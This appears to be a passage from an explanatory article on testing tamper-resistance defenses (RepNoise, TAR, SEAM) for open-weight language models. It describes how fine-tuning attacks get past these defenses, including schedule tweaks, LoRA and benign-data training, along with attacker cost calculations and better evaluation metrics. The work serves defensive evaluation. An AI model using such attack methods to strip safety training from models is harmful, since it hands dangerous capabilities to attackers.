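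*Representation Noising* (2024) also acknowledges RepNoise's sensitivity to the random seed as a limitation. The defense withstood three passes through the harmful data with one seed, but an attack at the same learning rate defeated it in one pass with another. The paper therefore omits averages over several seeds.

Testing with a single seed can also rank two defenses in the wrong order. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compares RepNoise with a newer defense, BECON. In one attack, RepNoise had a harmfulness score of 9.6 with the first seed, far better than BECON's 34.3. With two other seeds, RepNoise scored 46.2 and 42.2, while BECON stayed at about 33. The rankings in the experiment by Zloczower and colleagues could also change with other seeds, since they used one seed per run.

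SEAM was more consistent on Llama-2-7B. Over 20 repetitions of each main attack, the standard deviation was at most 1.2 points for harmfulness and 1.4 for capability. The highest average harmfulness was 5.5%, so a few more attempts with the same settings would be unlikely to pass 10%.

### Small changes to the attack

Qi and colleagues found that slightly changing the setup could work even better than changing the seed. When they replaced the developers' training programs with a standard one, attacks on both RepNoise and TAR became more reliable. A small change to the training schedule consistently defeated TAR.

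They traced this to the start of the attack. TAR's gradients were extremely large in the first few steps, which probably caused updates big enough to damage the model. When training was stable from the start, the loss fell smoothly and the dangerous knowledge largely returned. The earlier attacks thus seem to have failed because of an unstable start that an attacker could avoid.

Switching the training data to just 100 harmless examples also restored much of the RepNoise model's tendency to give harmful answers. The knowledge needed for those answers must still have been in the weights, because the examples contained none of it.

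Averaging test results can hide such weaknesses. TAR's main results were averages over 28 attacks, 20 of which were variations on fine-tuning with one biology dataset. The two attacks that used LoRA largely broke the protection but had little effect on the average. Qi and colleagues argue that the worst result matters more for security, since an attacker can choose the attack that works.

### What a failed attempt costs

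Both kinds of attacker lose little when an attempt fails, provided they kept a copy of the original. A cracker whose edit causes a crash loses the time it took to run the program, and an attacker whose model collapses loses one training run, which Casper and colleagues estimate may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

Because attempts are cheap, even a low success rate is enough. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

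1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

An attack with a 5% chance of success per attempt has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 40 attempts. If each attempt costs $30, the average cost of a success is $30 / 0.05 = $600. A defense that stops 95% of attacks may therefore add only a few hundred dollars to the cost of getting a harmful model.

The formula assumes that each attempt succeeds or fails by chance. If a guard or a trap stops the same attack every time, repeating it is useless, so the attacker has to learn from each failure instead. Software guards have an advantage here, because a cracker learns little from a crash.

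An attacker gets more feedback from each run, and software can use it to choose the next settings automatically. Hossain and colleagues used a program that did this for their 40 trials of each attack. At tens of dollars per trial, a 40-trial search would cost between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars.

A cracker's attempts probably cost less money, but finding the next edit to try can take skilled work. Qiu and colleagues' tool automates part of that work, so guards may not always have this advantage.

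### Measuring the whole attack

A test that measures a model only before and after an attack can miss the moment when the attacker would have stopped. *TamperTest* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) measures the model every 100 steps during 500 steps of harmful training. Models sometimes recovered temporarily rather than getting steadily worse.

At each checkpoint, they calculate

score = safety × capability

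where safety is the share of questions about dangerous biology that the model gets wrong, and capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. They combine the scores from the whole attack into one number, so a model that holds out for 400 steps does better than one that fails after 50.

Among 11 models, TAR's version of Llama 3 came last, with 0.145. A similar model without a special defense, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 0.316. The TAR model's safety stayed high throughout the attack, but its average capability was only 0.144, which is worse than guessing. This may be partly because the model often doesn't answer in the required format. Hossain and colleagues found that it gave no letter in 22% of its answers to another multiple-choice test, even before an attack.

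Multiplying safety by capability makes sense for a defense that should keep the model both safe and useful. It doesn't suit a self-destructing model, which is supposed to lose capability during an attack. Suppose a collapsed model guesses on every four-option question. It gets 75% of the biology questions wrong and 25% of the general ones right:

0.75 × 0.25 ≈ 0.19

Now suppose an attack on an ordinary model succeeds, and the model answers 60% of both kinds of question correctly:

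0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24

The second model scores higher, although the attacker got what they wanted only in that case.

Averaging harmfulness over the attack can also be misleading, because the attacker needs only one harmful copy that still works. For a self-destructing model, a more useful measure is the highest harmfulness among checkpoints whose capability is still above some minimum. If harmfulness reaches 60% halfway through the attack while the model still works, the defense has failed, even if the model collapses by the end.

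### Telling delay from lasting protection

The simplest way to detect whether a defense only delays an attack is to keep training. Zloczower and colleagues cite earlier advice on testing defenses against adversarial examples, to double the length of an attack and check that it doesn't become more successful. If harmfulness is still rising when the test ends, the test has measured only a delay. If harmfulness levels off well below that of an undefended model and stays there through several doublings, the protection may last.

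For SEAM, researchers should also check whether an attacker could save a usable copy of the model before it collapses. They could repeat the slow attacks and save checkpoints often, especially between the amounts of training that left the model working and those that destroyed it. They should run the same attacks on an undefended model to see how much damage comes from long training alone. Adding LoRA and mixed data to the attacks would show whether an attacker can train indefinitely without causing the collapse.

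Testers should also run each attack with several seeds, search over its settings, and report the worst result alongside the average. Researchers other than the developers should run at least some of these tests. A review by Casper and colleagues, cited by Hossain and colleagues, found that developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, but that the best defenses last only several hundred steps when others attack them.

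Even thorough tests can't cover every attack, so Qi and colleagues recommend that developers state exactly which attacks a defense is supposed to withstand. They compare this to the TL-15 rating for safes, which certifies that a safe can resist an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. A similar rating for a self-destructing model would specify the attacker's training method, data and computing budget, and guarantee that no copy saved within that budget was both harmful and capable.
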